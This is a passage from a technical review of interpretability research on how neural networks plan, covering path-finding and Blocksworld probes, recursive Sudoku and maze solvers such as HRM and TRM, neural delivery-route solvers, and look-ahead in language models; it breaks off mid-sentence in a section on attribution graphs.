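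They also tested trees that branch at every step, so the network could never just follow the only available edge. Next-token training began to work on these trees, though multi-token training usually still did better. This may be why Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to plan with ordinary next-token training, since its trees often branch along the way. Multi-token training also helped with problems that have interacting constraints. In 3-SAT, where the task is to make a set of logical conditions true all at once, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% when networks were trained to predict seven tokens ahead.

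In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the cheat in another way, by asking only for the first node after the start. A small transformer could then learn to plan three steps ahead, but it learned nothing at four. This revises the earlier finding of complete failure. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4 (March 2026), which the researchers could prompt with examples but not fine-tune, reached seven without writing out any reasoning. Removing the cheat therefore solves only part of the problem, because a training signal that rewards only complete success is still hard to learn from.

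Xu and colleagues trained each model on a single path length. Models that had learned a shorter length could solve paths of up to eight steps better than chance, although training directly on six steps failed. This helps explain why training failed on path-star graphs but succeeded for Saparov and colleagues, whose training mix included easy graphs from which a network could build up to harder ones. In most of the cases the small transformer solved, its attention was concentrated on the path back from the goal. In the cases it failed, attention was spread evenly across the paths, with about 20% on the correct one when there were five paths. This pattern fits backward chaining, but Xu and colleagues did not intervene on the attention to confirm that the model works this way.

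### Future actions in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. It is also a path-finding problem, since each arrangement is a node and each legal move is an edge. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) treats a version with four blocks as a graph of 73 nodes. Usually, though, the prompt contains only the rules and the starting and goal arrangements, so a model has to work out the edges. A block can't move while another is on top of it, so putting a block down may bury one that the player needs later.

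In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on plans of up to six steps. The models were given the correct earlier steps and filled in the missing block in lines such as "pick-up ___". On the hardest puzzles, they completed 61% and 63% of plans without a mistake. The analysis used 400 puzzles that the models had solved.

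To trace where each answer came from, Men and colleagues scored the attention weights in every layer:

I = | Σₕ Aₕ × ∂L/∂Aₕ |

where Aₕ is the attention weight between two tokens in head h, and L is the prediction error. This is an attribution method applied to connections inside the network. The description of the goal scored highly at every step, and recent steps scored higher than earlier ones.

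Men and colleagues trained probes to predict the blocks in future steps. At the first step, a probe could predict the sixth step's block with 51% accuracy, compared with 17% for a uniform guess among six colours, and accuracy rose as the sixth step came closer. The 51% figure is the best result among several probes and comes from only about 80 test puzzles, a sample size that alone gives a margin of error of roughly 11 points. They also did not train similar probes on the text of the puzzle or on an untrained model, so the probe may have computed some of the answers itself.

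Their causal test blocked attention to the blocks named in all earlier steps, then restored it one step at a time. Restoring the second step alone raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24 in Vicuna-7B. Men and colleagues conclude that the model is not greedy, meaning that it plans beyond the next move. However, even a greedy model would need the earlier steps to determine where the blocks are now. A stronger test would edit the representation from which the probe reads a future move and check whether the current move changes, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban.

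Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, object that filling in blanks makes the task much easier. They fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write whole plans, and it solved 97% to 100% of new puzzles with three to five blocks. They probed for a transition model instead of future moves, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the 51% result. From the middle layers on, the probes classified actions as legal or illegal almost perfectly, but they were much worse at identifying which block was on top of which.

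Emami and colleagues tested the models on puzzles with six to ten blocks but ran no interventions. Models trained on efficient plans reached the goal in 59% of puzzles with six blocks and 6% of those with ten. Models trained on random sequences of legal moves never reached the goal, although probes could still decode from their activations which actions were legal.

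## Recursive networks that solve Sudoku and mazes

Unlike path-finding, Sudoku has interacting constraints, because every entry restricts the rest. The player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, each column and each 3 × 3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9. If a row's two blank cells need a 2 and a 7, either order satisfies the row, so the choice depends on the columns and boxes, whose own blank cells depend on other rows. A digit must fit its row, column and box together with every other entry, whereas the interaction term from the first section covers only two conditions at a time. The player can enter the digits in any order, so Sudoku tests how a network handles interacting constraints but not how far ahead it plans.

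### Two states that update each other

Guan Wang and colleagues introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in 2025. It has 27 million parameters, and it proposes digits for all the cells at once and then revises them. For every cell, it keeps two sets of activations, a low-level state z_L and a high-level state z_H. With x for the encoded puzzle, one cycle consists of

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H + x), twice

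z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

where f_L and f_H are small transformers. Two cycles make a segment, and the network runs up to 16 segments. After each one, an output layer converts the high-level state into digits, and a second output, the halting head, decides whether to stop. The training set came from 1,000 very hard puzzles, with many reshuffled versions of each.

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller relative, uses a single two-layer network for both updates. Illouz explains in *Resample the Answer* (2026) that TRM has a reasoning state and an answer state, which the output layer converts into digits. In each round, TRM updates the reasoning state six times, using the puzzle and both states, then updates the answer state once. A step has three rounds, and the standard run has 16 steps. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that HRM solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme, a collection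 of very hard puzzles, and a TRM with five million parameters solves 87.4%.

### True and spurious fixed points

Both networks apply the same function over and over, so researchers can follow the hidden state as it moves from one step to the next. If F stands for a whole segment, a fixed point is a state z* that the segment leaves unchanged:

z* = F(z*, x)

A fixed point is true if its digits solve the puzzle and spurious if they don't. Either kind is attracting if nearby states move towards it.

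A rule with a single number shows what can happen:

z′ = 1.5z − 0.5z³

The update rule has attracting fixed points at −1 and 1 and a repelling one at 0. Here 1 represents the solution and −1 represents a wrong grid. A state that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.998 after eight updates, and one that starts at −0.1 reaches −0.998. A state that starts at 0.001 is still below 0.1 after eleven updates, then passes 0.99 within another eight. An unchanging rule can therefore produce a long delay followed by a quick finish.

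In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found a similar pattern in HRM. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, it usually drops a little, stays level for many segments and then falls abruptly to zero. The average looks smooth because the abrupt drops come at different segments for different puzzles.

Two-dimensional plots of the hidden states show four patterns. On some puzzles the state reaches the solution within a few segments, and on others it stays near one point before jumping to the solution. When the network fails, the state either wanders or settles at a spurious fixed point. In one example with both a true and a spurious fixed point, the state moved towards whichever was closer.

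To explain why a wrong grid might hold the network, Ren and Liu counted rule violations:

E = Σ max(0, count − 1)

The sum covers every digit in every row, column and box, so a correct grid scores zero. E rose slightly and then fell to zero between the spurious point and the true one. Interacting constraints can create such a barrier, because correcting one wrong digit may cause new conflicts until other digits change too. Ren and Liu caution that this does not show that HRM minimises E.

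Fixed points also matter for HRM's training, which saves computation by tracing the error back through only the last updates in each segment. If θ stands for the parameters and J for the derivative of F with respect to z, the exact expression at a fixed point is

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

The training method leaves out the factor (I − J)⁻¹, which does little harm if the state has settled and J is small. But on puzzles with only one row or one cell left to fill, HRM kept the correct answer only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed even with a single blank cell. Ren and Liu attribute this to HRM having trained only on very hard puzzles, which gave it little practice at keeping a finished grid unchanged. Adding partly solved copies to the training set removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles to 59.9%.

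### Several attempts at each puzzle

HRM always starts from the same state, so running it twice gives the same answer. Ren and Liu varied its attempts by relabelling the digits, for example swapping every 2 with every 7, which leaves the logic of the puzzle unchanged. They also used ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. The final answer was the most common one among the runs that halted in time.

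| Attempts | Original training | With partly solved puzzles added |
|---|---|---|
| One | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved versions | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM seems to guess rather than reason. They argue that it makes no steady progress towards the solution, and that the number of attempts should matter less to a system that reasons.

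HRM can't be guessing by filling cells at random, since 50 blank cells allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Its attempts at a puzzle also don't behave like independent draws. If each of nine relabelled attempts had an independent 55% chance of success, at least one would succeed on more than 99.9% of puzzles. The measured accuracy after voting was 73.2%. The vote may have discarded some correct answers, but the gap suggests that HRM tends to fail repeatedly on the same puzzles.

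The repeated updates are also essential. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained transformers of similar size on the same data. One that processed each puzzle in a single pass solved at most 0.4% of test puzzles, while one that repeatedly updated a single state solved up to 51.4%. Conventional solvers also benefit from extra attempts, so this benefit doesn't rule out reasoning either. Dillon (2026), in *Speed is Confidence*, points to algorithm portfolios, which run several solvers in parallel and stop when one succeeds.

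The best evidence for Ren and Liu's view is that relabelling the digits affects the result, since a solver that worked purely by the rules would treat 2 and 7 alike. Dillon found the same weakness in TRM: after relabelling, it could solve 89% of the puzzles it had previously failed. "Guessing" is therefore a fair description if it means that the network commits to one complete candidate and that irrelevant details affect which one. The results do not show that the network reaches this candidate without using the constraints.

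Neither network compares several finished grids, but TRM can usually detect whether a single grid is correct. In Illouz's tests, its halting head rejected 99.3% of the wrong grids and none of the correct ones. Illouz then built a search program around the network that restarted it on each rejected puzzle up to 64 times, with random values in the answer state. This raised accuracy from 85.9% to 99.4%.

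### Trapped, delayed or unfinished

A network that gives a wrong answer after 16 steps may only need more steps. Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, ran two versions of TRM for 512 steps on 1,000 hard puzzles. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for a version with attention, and from 74.4% to 91.9% for one without. In the attention version, half of the late solutions came after step 62. These solutions were again abrupt, and for 99.3% of these puzzles the answer state changed more at the solving step than at any earlier one. On puzzles that remained unsolved, the state was still changing substantially at step 512, so it had not settled at a spurious fixed point.

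Illouz found that extra steps alone solved 73.8% of TRM's Sudoku failures, so permanent traps could explain at most 26.2% of them. On a mixed set of Sudoku and other pencil puzzles, extra steps solved only 15.6% of the failures, so permanent traps could matter much more there. Ren and Liu had allowed for both temporary and permanent traps, but a temporary trap may not be an attracting fixed point.

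In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) attribute such delays to saddle points, which attract a state from some directions and repel it in others. In related recursive networks, slow runs passed close to saddle points whose decoded answers were almost correct. These answers were grids with repeated digits in Sudoku and dead ends in mazes. In a small network the team trained to solve systems of equations, wrong answers were attracting fixed points early in training and became saddle points when the network learned the task. HRM might therefore have more permanent traps than stronger networks do, although Lai and colleagues did not test it.

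Permanent traps do exist in TRM. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a state near a wrong answer that changed by only about two parts in ten million per step. When the researchers added a tentative digit to the puzzle as if it were a clue, the same state changed by 22.5% in one step and later reached the correct solution. The one-number rule shows how this can happen. Adding 0.2 to every update removes the fixed points near −1 and 0, so a state that starts at −1 drifts up to the only one left, near 1.16. Shi and colleagues proved that spurious fixed points can vanish this way in networks trained on 4 × 4 Sudoku. Their full method, which tries many tentative digits and equivalent versions of the puzzle, solved 99.70% of Sudoku-Extreme without an outside check on the answers.

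### Gradual on Sudoku, almost immediate on mazes

Rodrigues and Kang tracked HRM's high-level state on 200 Sudoku puzzles, of which it solved 93. On the solved puzzles, the size of each update fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 as the states converged on a compact region. On the failed ones, the states stayed scattered and kept oscillating. Rodrigues and Kang relate the oscillation to Ren and Liu's spurious attractors, but it fits the wandering pattern better than settling on a wrong answer.

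On 30 × 30 mazes, by contrast, Rodrigues and Kang found that HRM produced valid paths in 24.7% of mazes at the first recorded step and 88.7% after one more update, then levelled off near 93%. The network can lay out most of a route at once because all the walls are visible from the start and no constraints interact.

Ren and Liu report a much lower maze accuracy of 74.5%, but they counted only exact matches with the reference path as correct. Krishna and colleagues found that many of TRM's apparent errors were valid alternative paths, so scoring may explain part of the difference. Most of the failures that Ren and Liu examined came from instability late in the run. Combining ten saved versions of the network raised the exact-match score to 92.1%, while swapping the start and the goal raised it only to 76.7%.

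HRM also uses its states differently on the two tasks. Rodrigues and Kang replaced one state during a run with the corresponding state from another puzzle. On Sudoku, inserting the other puzzle's high-level state pushed the output towards that puzzle's digits, even overwriting some of the original clues. Inserting the low-level state had no such effect. Similarly, Illouz found that randomising TRM's answer state corrected 56.8% of the Sudoku failures that remained after extra steps, while randomising the reasoning state corrected 1.8%.

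On mazes, the low-level state mattered more in the middle of the run. Inserting another maze's low-level state from the fifth segment on reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while inserting the high-level state had little effect until the last segment, when it reduced the share by 26 points. Setting the low-level state to zero at any one segment reduced the share by no more than 4.5 points, so this ablation alone would have made the state look unimportant. The network can apparently rebuild a missing state from the maze and the high-level state, but a state from the wrong maze gives it incorrect information.

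### Readable constraints without a clear mechanism

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes to detect whether a cell's current digit repeated another in its row, column or box. Accuracy rose from about 74% at the first segment to about 88% at the last. To test whether HRM uses this information, they removed the probe's direction w, scaled to length 1, from the activations:

z′ = z − (z · w)w

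Removing this direction affected HRM's answers no more than removing random directions did. HRM therefore does not depend on that one direction, but it may still use information about rule violations. Probes trained with different random seeds found somewhat different directions for the same information, so the network may hold other copies of it.

Sparse autoencoders were no more successful at isolating a mechanism. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by about 3.4. HRM's computation may be spread over many features, or activity may be a poor measure of a feature's importance. Researchers have found nothing in HRM as easy to read and edit as the path channels of the Sokoban network.

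### Mapping how cells affect one another

A heatmap gives each of the 81 cells one score, but a Sudoku rule relates cells to each other. In one network, each cell might influence the others in its row, and in another network the others in its column. The heatmaps could be identical. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, separate such cases by adding random noise to the activations at one cell, v, and measuring the change at every other cell, u:

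A[u, v] = ‖z_perturbed[u] − z_clean[u]‖

Repeating this for every v gives a map with 81 × 81 entries. The locality of a cell's influence is the share of the total change that stays in its neighbourhood N(v):

L(v) = Σ_{u in N(v)} A[u, v] / Σ_u A[u, v]

For Sudoku, N(v) is the 3 × 3 box. In HRM's high-level state, 37.4% of the change stayed inside the box, compared with 19.3% for TRM and 11.1% for an even spread. On mazes, where N(v) reaches one step along the path, TRM's share was 58.0% within an update, against a baseline of 2.6%, but fell to 3.9% by the next cycle. Each update to the high-level state acts mainly on nearby cells rather than on the whole board at once, and repetition spreads the effects.

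Miyanishi and Morimura then compared the Sudoku maps with the rules. Of all pairs of different cells, 10% share a box, 7.5% share only a row, 7.5% share only a column, and 75% share none of these. If the network passed information mainly between cells that constrain each other, the first three groups should account for a larger share of the influence than of the pairs.

The result depended on the size of the disturbance. For extremely small changes, measured with derivatives, HRM's low-level update sent about 25% of the influence along columns, more than three times what an even spread would give. With noise large enough to disrupt the answer, the influence was spread almost evenly across the other cells. The comparison with large noise excludes the disturbed cell, but the locality score includes it, so that cell probably accounts for much of the 37.4%.

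Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that the network's response to the constraints is a collective property, which adding noise to single cells doesn't reveal. Random noise may also produce activations that never occur in normal use. Replacing one cell's activations with those for a different digit would test more directly whether the network passes on the consequences of an entry.

Even a perfect map of this kind covers only pairs of cells. Suppose a cell's row contains 1, 2 and 3, its column 4, 5 and 6, and its box 7 and 8. The cell must be 9, but this follows only from all eight entries together. The map could show that each of the eight affects the cell without showing that all eight are required to determine its value.

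## Networks that plan delivery routes

In the travelling salesman problem, a driver has to visit every stop on a map once and return to the start by the shortest route. If π₁ to πₙ is the order of the stops and d the distance between two of them, the length to minimise is

L = d(π₁, π₂) + d(π₂, π₃) + … + d(πₙ, π₁)

The capacitated version adds a depot, an order for each customer and a van with limited room. The van can make several trips from the depot, as long as the orders on each trip fit. As in Sudoku, the constraints interact, because every order on a trip takes up room that another might need. Unlike Sudoku solutions, some valid routes are better than others because they are shorter. Conventional programs can find the shortest route, or one very close to it, so researchers can measure how much longer a network's route is, in per cent, which they call the optimality gap.

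### A five-stop example

Suppose the depot lies on a straight road and the van holds 10 crates.

| Customer | Position | Order |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 km east | 2 crates |
| B | 2 km west | 5 crates |
| C | 5 km east | 3 crates |
| D | 6 km east | 5 crates |
| E | 8 km west | 5 crates |

The van delivers to A first. B is now 3 km away and C is 4 km away, but C is the better choice. The orders from A, C and D fill the van exactly and take a 12 km trip. The orders from B and E fill it again and take a 16 km trip, for a total of 28 km. If the van goes to B instead, it has only three crates left, too few for D or E. Its best option is then to return to the depot and make two more trips, one to C and D and one to E, for a total of 34 km. A van that always drives to the nearest customer whose order fits travels 44 km.

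If two crates move from E's order to D's, A, C and D no longer fit in one load, but A, B and E fit in one and C and D fit in another. B becomes the better choice, although nothing about A, B or C has changed.

| Conditions | Shortest total if B is next | Shortest total if C is next |
|---|---|---|
| Van with unlimited room | 30 km | 28 km |
| Van with 10 crates | 34 km | 28 km |
| Van with 10 crates, two crates moved from E to D | 30 km | 38 km |

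The first row shows that a nearby stop can be wrong even without a capacity limit, because of the driving it leaves for later.

### How a neural solver builds a route

A neural route solver usually picks one stop at a time. An encoder turns the map into a set of activations for each stop, and a decoder uses them to score every possible next stop. A mask then removes the stops the van has already visited and those whose orders no longer fit in the van. The solver adds the stop with the highest remaining score to the route and repeats.

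The mask guarantees a valid route even if the network encodes nothing about capacity. However, it only checks whether the next order fits. When the van is at A, the mask allows B, and it excludes D and E only after the van has gone to B.

Most of the research concerns three solvers. AM (Attention Model) and POMO, both trained with reinforcement learning, process the map once with a large encoder, then use a small decoder to choose each stop. LEHD ("light encoder, heavy decoder"), trained on known good routes, has one encoder layer and six decoder layers. The decoder layers recompute the activations of the remaining stops before every choice.

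### Features for boundaries and clusters

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer similar to AM. They trained the solver on maps of 100 random stops, where its tours were about 99% optimal, and collected the encoder's final activations from 100,000 maps. The autoencoder split each stop's activations into four times as many features, of which at most a tenth were active.

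To identify a feature, they overlaid ten maps and coloured each stop by how active the feature was there. Some features were active at stops on the outer boundary of the map, others in dense clusters, and others along a line or curve dividing the map in two. These patterns matter for routing. For example, the shortest tour visits the boundary stops in their order around the edge.

The labels are based on visual inspection, so other explanations are possible. When stops are spread evenly over a square, those on the outer boundary are also close to the square's sides, so a feature that encodes only position could look like a boundary detector. The researchers also chose the autoencoder's settings partly by how interpretable its features looked.

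Narad and colleagues did not change any feature to see whether the route changed, and they describe their analysis as primarily correlational. The study also did not look for representations of future stops or include vehicle capacities.

### Probing for the best next stop

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used optimal tours for a more specific test in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*. On each map, they found a point where the optimal tour and a nearest-stop tour diverged. In one case, the optimal tour went from stop 4 to stop 3, although stop 5 was closer. A map can have several optimal tours, so they also checked that forcing the move to stop 5, or forbidding the move to stop 3, made the best tour longer.

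They then trained linear probes to tell the optimal move from the nearest-stop move. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random optimal move above a random nearest-stop move. On maps of 20 stops, the AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 for probes on the three solvers' final activations, compared with 0.64 for a probe that used only distances. The solvers therefore compute information that helps avoid short-sighted choices.

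In LEHD, two of the 128 final activations at each stop carried nearly all of the relevant information. Setting both to zero raised the optimality gap on 100-stop maps from 0.57% to 60.43%, while keeping only those two gave a gap of 0.65%. Removing just one raised the gap only to 0.90% or 1.80%, so each can largely stand in for the other. But LEHD computes its scores directly from the final activations, so the experiment locates the result without explaining how the network reaches it.

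The evidence on capacity is weaker. Probes could often predict whether two customers shared a trip in a near-optimal solution, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.93 on maps of 100 customers. AM had the highest score but was not the best solver. Another probe estimated the sum of two order sizes from the product of the two customers' activations, which imitates an attention calculation. For POMO, it explained 95% of the variation after the first layer but only 13% after the last. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such solvers may rely on the mask to enforce capacity. However, a probe that read the two sets of activations separately still explained 87%, so POMO's activations still encoded the order sizes. The test did not cover the room left in the van, which also affects whether an order fits.

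### Stops beyond the next one

Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, looked for plans that extend several stops ahead. Their linear probes scored every unvisited stop to predict which one the solver would visit a given number of steps later, whether or not that choice was optimal. The table gives the probes' accuracy for LEHD's fifth decoder layer on maps of 100 stops. With 50 stops left, a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

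| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All choices | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Only when the next stop is not the nearest | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% | 15.2% |

For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply after the first step. The second row shows that LEHD's result does not depend on the solver going to the nearest stop, but it doesn't rule out other geometric shortcuts, such as a representation of which stops lie close to the next one.

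To test whether LEHD uses this information, Askari and colleagues took its second choice for the next stop and worked out which stops would follow if the solver had to go there. They then edited the activations of the second to fifth stops on that alternative route:

r′ = r + αw / ‖w‖²

where r is the activations at a stop and w the probe's weights for that position in the route. The edit raises the probe's score for the stop by α. It made LEHD favour the alternative more, even though the researchers had not edited either candidate for the next stop. Random directions, or edits to stops further along the route, had little effect. This is good evidence of look-ahead. The results are average shifts in the scores of the two candidates, however, so they don't show how often LEHD would actually have changed its choice.

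A second experiment moved the later stops of the alternative route closer together on the map, without changing the network. LEHD again shifted towards that route, and POMO shifted much less. This confirms that later stops affect LEHD's choice, though any good solver should respond when one of its options becomes shorter.

LEHD also uses the position of the starting point, where the tour has to end. The researchers replaced the starting point's activations with those of a stop that the solver had already visited. If this stop lay in almost the opposite direction, LEHD tended to visit the remaining stops in reverse order. Its new route had an overlap of 0.54 with the reversed order and 0.39 with the original order. For POMO, the overlap with the original order stayed at about 0.96.

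POMO follows a fixed pattern, circling its starting point clockwise while moving back and forth between the edge and the middle of the map. AM does much the same anticlockwise. The pattern works on maps of the size used in training but not on larger ones. On maps with evenly spread stops, POMO's optimality gap rose from 0.85% with 100 stops to 51.84% with 1,000, while LEHD's rose from 0.57% to 3.21%.

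### Capacity and the use of the findings

When vehicles had limited capacity, the probes again found several future stops in LEHD's activations, and editing those activations again shifted its choice. But the probes ranked all unvisited customers, whether or not their orders fit in the vehicle, and the analysis excluded predictions that crossed a return to the depot. The results therefore reveal little about how LEHD decides which orders to combine on a trip. Changing the depot's activations no longer reversed the route. Askari and colleagues suggest that LEHD has to balance capacity against the distance home, but they did not test this directly.

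They used the findings mainly to propose better solvers. They suggested training on more varied maps, and tried this by retraining the solvers on clustered stops. POMO then made its swings within each cluster before moving to the next. On evenly spread maps of 1,000 stops, POMO's gap fell to 36.95% and LEHD's to 1.76%, although LEHD's gap on maps of 100 stops rose slightly, from 0.57% to 0.85%. They also suggested training LEHD to predict several stops at once, but left this for future work. Similar training had helped the path-finding networks that Huang and colleagues studied.

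### Programs that imitate a solver

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, took a different approach. They built a second solver, the student, that imitates POMO or LEHD using short programs that people can read. Each program scores the possible next stops by its own rule. A small neural network, the router, decides how much weight each program gets in the current situation. The probability that the student goes to stop a in situation s is

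π(a | s) = Σₘ wₘ(s) Vₘ(a | s)

where Vₘ is the probability that program m gives the stop and wₘ is the program's weight.

Training alternates between the router and the programs:

1. Ordinary gradient training adjusts the router to bring the student's probabilities closer to the original solver's.
2. For each program, the method collects cases where it had a high weight but preferred a different stop from the original. A language model diagnoses the mistakes and rewrites the program.
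3. When progress stalls, the language model writes new programs for the cases that every existing program gets wrong.
4. The method removes programs that the student can do without.

One of the resulting programs scores a stop by

−(distance to the stop) + (1.5 + 2p) × (distance from the stop to its nearest unvisited neighbour)

where p is the share of the tour already completed. Halfway through, a stop 0.10 away with a neighbour at 0.02 scores −0.05. A stop 0.15 away whose nearest neighbour is at 0.10 scores +0.10, so the program prefers it. The rule collects isolated stops before they become expensive detours.

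The next table covers maps of 100 stops. The extra length is relative to the original solver, not to the optimum. "With search" means that both solvers make many attempts and keep the best.

| Original solver and task | Same next stop | Extra length, single attempt | Extra length, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, no capacity limit | 94.1% | 3.79% | 0.07% |
| LEHD, no capacity limit | 94.7% | 2.57% | 0.34% |
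| POMO, with capacities | 86.5% | 3.94% | 1.25% |
| LEHD, with capacities | 85.1% | 3.53% | 2.16% |

The student's routes are therefore about as good as the original's. The agreement between their choices is less impressive than it looks, because always going to the nearest stop matches about 83% of the choices in good tours. The full routes also usually differ. If each choice matched independently 94% of the time, fewer than 1 in 100 tours of 100 stops would match from start to finish.

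The programs do explain the student's own choices. Removing the program with the highest weight changed the next stop in 94.3% of cases for the POMO student without capacities and 65.2% with them. Removing a random program changed it in less than 1% of cases. People can also repair the student by editing its code. On maps where all the stops lay in a narrow diagonal band, the student went out along the band without leaving any stops for the way back. Adding rules for keeping to one side cut its optimality gap from 24.16% to 7.01%.

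The router remains unreadable, and route length depends substantially on it. With the programs fixed, a one-layer router produced routes 16.33% longer than the original's, and a two-layer router produced routes 10.03% longer.

The programs only imitate the original solver. Duan and colleagues state that their method explains behaviour, not internal mechanisms. On larger maps with 500 stops, the student's tours were 14.6% shorter than those of the POMO network it had learned from, so the two can't be using the same procedure.

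### Checking explanations against the best route

In the five-stop example, an explanation of the choice at A should account for why C is better than B and why moving two crates between D and E reverses this. Boundary and cluster features depend only on where the stops are, so they would not change when the crates are moved. A probe for future stops could show that the network already represents D as the stop after C, and editing that representation could show that it affects the choice. Neither result would show that the network picked D because the three orders fill the van.

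The programs can express such reasons, but a single rule is rarely enough. One program from the POMO student mainly favours customers whose distance from the depot exceeds their distance from the van. At A, this difference is 1 for C and D and −1 for B and E, so the rule correctly favours going east. It still does so after the two crates move, when B is better. Another program rewards orders that leave exactly enough room for some other order. It rewards both B, which leaves room for C's three crates, and C, which leaves room for D's five. The student can choose correctly both before and after the move only if the router or other programs change their outputs when the orders change.

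The known optimum shows which choice is right and how much worse a mistake makes the route, but a network could make the right choice for the wrong reason. The optimum is most useful for designing tests. Researchers could give a solver pairs of maps like the two versions of the example, where a change in distant orders reverses the best choice, and check whether the solver's choice and its representation of later stops change together.

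None of the four studies did this, but Duan and colleagues ran a related test on POMO. One of the student's programs favours customers surrounded by large unfilled orders. They moved just enough of this demand elsewhere to make the program prefer another customer, without changing any locations or the room left in the van. The student's preference shifted in the predicted direction in 97% of cases, but POMO's in only 56%.

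## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A language model builds its output one piece at a time, as the neural route solvers do. Its attention heads can read activations from earlier positions, so what it computes while predicting one token remains available when it predicts later ones. Basic training teaches the model only to predict the next token, but it can improve later predictions by changing what the model computes at earlier positions.

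### Preparation or useful by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for why a model's activations often contain information about later tokens. Under "pre-caching", the model computes features for use in predicting a later token, even though they do not help predict the next one. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that are most useful for the next token also happen to be useful later. Only pre-caching involves preparing for later tokens, but a probe could predict those tokens from the activations in either case.

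Wu and colleagues separated the two by changing the training. Normally, an error at position 20 also produces a training signal for the earlier positions whose activations it used. In "myopic" training, position 20 can still use those activations, but its errors produce no training signal for the earlier positions. A myopic network therefore cannot be trained to pre-cache, so the performance gap between it and an ordinary network measures how much pre-caching helps.

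They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. The network reads a series of random numbers x and switches z, and at each position n it has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

where zₙ is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The value sin(10xₙ) is useless at position n, but computing it there and storing it is much easier than computing ten sines at once later on. Probes showed that a two-layer transformer with ordinary training did compute it there. With p = 0.3, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for a myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero. With p = 0.01, a stored sine has only about a 10% chance of ever being needed, yet the errors were still far apart, at 0.096 and 1.10.

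On ordinary text, by contrast, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a prediction error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit of context. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a family of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so larger models seem to prepare more for later tokens.

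Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at some positions will also appear at others, where it does not help predict the next token. In tiny models trained on children's stories, they found errors of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from their stricter version of myopic training, which also stops later errors from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier activations for attention.

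In Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on all later ones. If pre-caching explained look-ahead, features with mostly later effects would be the most useful for predicting future tokens. But they were less useful than features with immediate effects for predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

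However, an average over ordinary text can hide preparation that matters in only a few places. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the planning horizon depends on the task. It was short for text generated by a formal grammar and longer for path-finding. A rhyming couplet is a better test than average text because its last word has to both rhyme and make sense, and the words already written may leave no rhyming word that makes sense.

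### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram that shows which features contributed to one output and how they affected one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, developed the method and described it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

The first step is to train a more readable substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, for the network's feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. When transcoder features replaced all the feed-forward layers in an 18-layer test model, it still chose the same next token as the original on 50%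 of a varied set of prompts.

The substitute model is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the researchers adapt it to a single prompt. They add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. They also copy the original model's attention weights and hold them fixed. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

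Fixing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

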